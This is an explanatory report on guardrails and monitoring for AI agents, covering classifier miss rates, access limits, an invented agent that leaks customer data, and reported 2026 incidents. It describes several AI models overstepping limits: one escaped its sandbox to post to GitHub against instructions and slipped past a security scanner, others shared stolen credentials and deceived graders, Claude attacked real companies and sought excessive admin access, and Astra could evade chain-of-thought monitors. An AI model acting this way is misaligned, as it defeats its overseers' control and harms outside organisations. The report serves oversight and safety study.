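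Anthropic's experiment shows some overlap of this kind. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). Adding their approval to auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even if the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the share would have reached only 90.5%, because the testers blocked so few commands overall.

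Guardrails that rely on the same evidence can miss the same cases. CARE, gpt-oss-safeguard and auto mode all judge text, but in the tests with hidden tools, each dangerous command had the same text as a safe one, so combining all three would not supply the missing information. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, harm from hidden tools fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, even though the same model made the decisions. A second guardrail therefore helps most when it uses different evidence from the first, such as the account's permissions or the result of a trial run.

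### Should the guarantee come from the architecture?

The argument for building limits into the architecture is that a small miss rate adds up over repeated attempts. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent attempts ten of them in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 84%. If the agent's database account doesn't have permission to delete tables, repeated attempts don't make a deletion more likely.

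Training the model to behave safely gives no such guarantee. In one experiment in *AgentDoG 1.5*, researchers trained a small Qwen model on examples of safe behaviour. Afterwards, 24% of attacks on one security benchmark still succeeded, down from 90%. On a different benchmark, the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 77% to 43%. The safety examples probably did not cause that drop, because training on ordinary tool use alone reduced the share to 36%.

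In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) argues that filtering actions as they happen usually can't make an agent with broad access safe, so companies should limit its access first. Koch would use run-time guardrails for clear rules that a computer can check before an action, especially when the harm would be hard to undo. For a purchasing agent, software can check that a supplier is on an approved list and send any order above €5,000 to a person. It can't reliably check whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so people have to audit that afterwards.

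Koch's paper presents no experiments, but one of Anthropic's internal incidents illustrates the problem of excessive access. Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Otherwise, whoever used the new role could have done far more damage, and other guardrails would have had many more dangerous actions to catch.

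Architectural limits can fail too. Somebody may configure them wrongly, as happened with the test environment that gave Claude models internet access. A limit also prevents only the actions it covers. If Patchwork can't delete the customer table but can edit its rows, it can still erase every customer's name.

Guardrails can also make agents less useful. An agent that can't change the structure of a database can't perform a migration. On SABER, agents safely completed 57.4% of tasks without an approval system, 48.6% with Caper and 47.9% with CARE. Part of the drop came from agents more often declining a task or stopping to ask the user. But on the tasks with hidden tools, Caper raised safe completion from 17.6% to 60.8%, because it gave agents feedback on what was wrong and let them try again.

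Better models can also reduce the risk substantially. Anthropic commissioned a test of whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection in this test seems to have come from the models. The 720 attempts repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. Willison wants more independent confirmation before concluding that Anthropic has solved the problem.

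A sensible arrangement for Patchwork would let the agent edit rows but allow only an engineer to delete tables. Deletion requests should then be rare enough for the engineer to read each one and check what the table is for. A classifier could screen unusual edits, and backups under a separate account would let the shop recover from harmful edits that the classifier misses.

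## What must be watched while agents run?

Suppose Patchwork, the invented repair agent, has passed all its tests, and a shop then lets it publish repairs in the shop's public code repository. The checkout page later fails for some customers. Patchwork reads the failed orders to reproduce the fault and saves them in a file as test data. It then repairs the page and publishes the repair along with the test data, so anyone can download those customers' names and addresses.

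The shop had permitted each of these steps. A guardrail that checks one action at a time could approve them all, because reading orders, writing tests and publishing repairs are ordinary parts of the job. The harm comes from the sequence, which moves private data to a public place. Patchwork's tests could not have caught the problem because they ran without internet access and before the shop added the permission. Customers also add tools and data after a release, and other agents may start using the same services.

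A monitor records and reviews what an agent does, during or after the run, so it may catch problems caused by such changes.

### Failures that earlier tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one took an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted its results to GitHub.

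OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and got past a security scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to remember instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, objects that a developer who keeps patching problems one after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI reports that improving results on tests built from these failures also led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures. A better answer would be evidence that the safeguards catch kinds of failure OpenAI did not use to build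 them.

### What each part of the record adds

The table shows how the parts of a monitoring system would help with Patchwork's leak.

| Part | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Action log | A list of every read, write and upload, with its time |
| Trace | The connection between the published file and the customers' orders |
| Review of the sequence | A warning that private data is about to become public |
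| Written reasoning | A clue to whether Patchwork knew that the orders were real |
| Agent identifier | Which run acted, for which shop and with whose permission |
| Alert | A message to someone who can act |
| Means to stop the run | A halt to the upload and to other runs with the same fault |
| Incident report | A warning to other shops that use Patchwork |

The log alone might not be much use, because the database query and the upload could be hours apart, with hundreds of other entries between them. A trace links the two by recording where each file came from.

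Related actions are sometimes spread across different runs. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a shared software service. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, argues that separate runs can develop a shared memory and some coordination that assessing any single run would not reveal.

Identifiers would help show who did what in such a service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research workloads used the same credential for it, and an investigator can't tell from that credential alone which agent left a note. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in July. It is also developing tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. But identifiers must also be protected from theft. The agents posted stolen credentials where other agents could use them, so the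 name on an account was poor evidence of who was acting.

### Coverage, detection and response

Let c be the share of harmful runs that a monitor covers, d the share of covered ones that it detects, and r the share of detected ones that a person or program stops in time. Then

share of harmful runs stopped in time = c × d × r

If c is 90%, d is 80% and r is 75%, the monitor leads to a timely stop in 54% of harmful runs. Perfect detection would raise this only to about 68%.

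Developers expanded their monitoring a great deal during 2026. In March, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they ended (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer, multi-stage system. Detectors that use little computation examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the actions, the reasoning and the whole sequence. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a similar system for customers' use of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment.

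| Monitor | Runs it covers | What follows a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, long-running model | Limited internal use | The session pauses and the user decides |
| OpenAI, research | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all use of Astra with tools | An alert, ideally within 30 minutes; staff may have to pause the run |
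| OpenAI, Astra's customers | All use with tools | A system that parallels the internal one |
| Anthropic, real-time classifier | Internal hacking evaluations; a modified version in higher-risk training | In evaluations, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Anthropic, offline monitors | Most other internal use of frontier agents | Review after the fact |

The table shows the coverage that the companies say they have or require. Both had gaps before the summer's incidents. OpenAI had not monitored the evaluations that led to the breach, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended. A gap can also last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters block answers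 rather than monitor agents, but the case shows why an outsider would want to know where a safeguard is running, as well as whether it exists.

There is less published evidence on detection. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but doesn't give a number. It rated all the missed actions as low severity. One of these was a command to end every process the agent could end on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, but another reviewer might reasonably have rated it more severe.

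Anthropic tested several monitors on transcripts of its own incidents. Its new real-time monitors caught the behaviour "reliably", although Anthropic had built them after the first incidents were discovered. Auto mode, the classifier in Claude Code, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Anthropic's filters against hacking misuse would have blocked all three, but the exercise's instructions alone triggered them, so they would presumably have blocked a harmless exercise as well. Anthropic leaves these filters and auto mode out of its hacking evaluations because they raise too many flags there.

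Anthropic also searched about 481 million old transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample for testing the search. A search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

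A monitor can detect a problem without anyone stopping it. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through the shared service, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity continued until the service became unavailable a week later. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is only partly reassuring, because an alert helps only if staff act on it, and because OpenAI was assessing its own system in hindsight.

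OpenAI's new rule addresses the June mistake. If responders can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

Even so, the two 30-minute periods could add up to an hour after the monitor first flags a problem. On 11 July, the agents first got Hugging Face's systems to reveal internal data at 04:38, and live credentials were on their message board by 05:04. An alert about the 04:38 step could have met the 30-minute goal and still come too late to prevent the agents from sharing the credentials, so OpenAI would have needed to act on one of the earlier signs.

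People can also dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes rejected warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less reliable

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can explain an ambiguous action. If Patchwork copies orders into a test file, its reasoning may show whether it thought the orders were invented examples. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders.

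Written reasoning can also mislead the people who read it. Claude attacked real companies and wrote in its reasoning that they were part of a simulation. Anthropic first reported that Claude attacked them because it believed this. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards this view and that the company's claims about Claude's beliefs had been too strong. When researchers changed the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's offline monitors, which read the reasoning, missed the incident because they treated the model's claim about a simulation as true.

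The signal is also weaker in OpenAI's newest flagship, Astra. OpenAI says the model has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It concludes that "Astra class models could evade our CoT [chain-of-thought] monitors under adversarial conditions". These were mostly tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

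Monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage from Astra's system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the fall as "a substantial decrease".

This makes one encouraging result about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. To take an invented example, if Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80%, while Astra misbehaved in 80 tasks and the monitor caught 50%, Astra would have half as many flags (40 against 80) despite misbehaving only a fifth less often. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, but if the monitor relied on written reasoning, we can't tell from the flags alone how much of the improvement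 is real.

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. If a grader penalises something in the reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down. Developers try to avoid this, but Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports a similar mistake at OpenAI. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

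A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of their layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

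Models may also misinterpret other models' reasoning. In another article, Fortune (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found AI analysis of the Hugging Face incident often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Fortune infers that AI monitors may be a weak defence. The evidence doesn't fully support that inference, because a monitor only has to notice that something is wrong, which is easier than explaining a complicated incident correctly. Still, an alert is easier for an engineer to dismiss if its explanation is confusing.

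OpenAI says developers need ways to audit models other than reading their reasoning. Detectors of internal activity and records kept by a network or database don't depend on what the model writes. In Patchwork's case, a trace from the orders to the public file would be enough to stop the upload, regardless of Patchwork's reasoning.

### Who gets to see the records?

Users can often see only their own sessions. OpenAI gave users of its long-running model better ways to inspect an agent's actions and the monitor's interventions. That could help a shop notice its own leak, but it wouldn't show that Patchwork had done the same thing elsewhere.

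Outside investigators can look across users and runs if the developer lets them. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Before the investigation had produced any findings, assembling material for METR led Anthropic to discover the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

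The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate the main findings about the breach, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's descriptions of this work do not mention a test of the new monitor, so OpenAI's own statements are still the only evidence for its claims about what the monitor detects.

Officials usually depend on what a company chooses or has to report. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that Anthropic began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Raftari describes an evaluation in May in which Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations. Google said that the model stopped each time and that the organisations were notified, but it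 reportedly made no public announcement at first because it judged that they had suffered no damage. Newspapers reported the case in September. Other developers might have checked their test environments sooner if they had known about it.

Reporting laws may not cover unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's rules may not reach the internal research model that did most of the work. This may be because the EU AI Act exempts research models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with Californian and European law in mind. The framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) says that OpenAI wants Congress to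 adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Such a law would help with incidents like these only if it also covered unreleased models.

Wider access increases the risk to privacy. A trace full enough to explain Patchwork's leak might contain the same names and addresses that Patchwork published, and anyone who can read the trace could leak them again. The company could remove personal details before sharing the trace, but then an outside auditor might not be able to tell whether the published orders were real. A compromise would be to share redacted traces widely and let a few investigators see the originals on the company's premises.

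Monitoring also takes computation. OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the runs it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. If Patchwork's average cost of $1.50 per bug were all inference, monitoring would add about 30 cents per bug. A company could save money by reviewing only a sample of runs, but as with long outputs, a small sample would probably miss a single run with a serious fault, such as the one that published a shop's orders.
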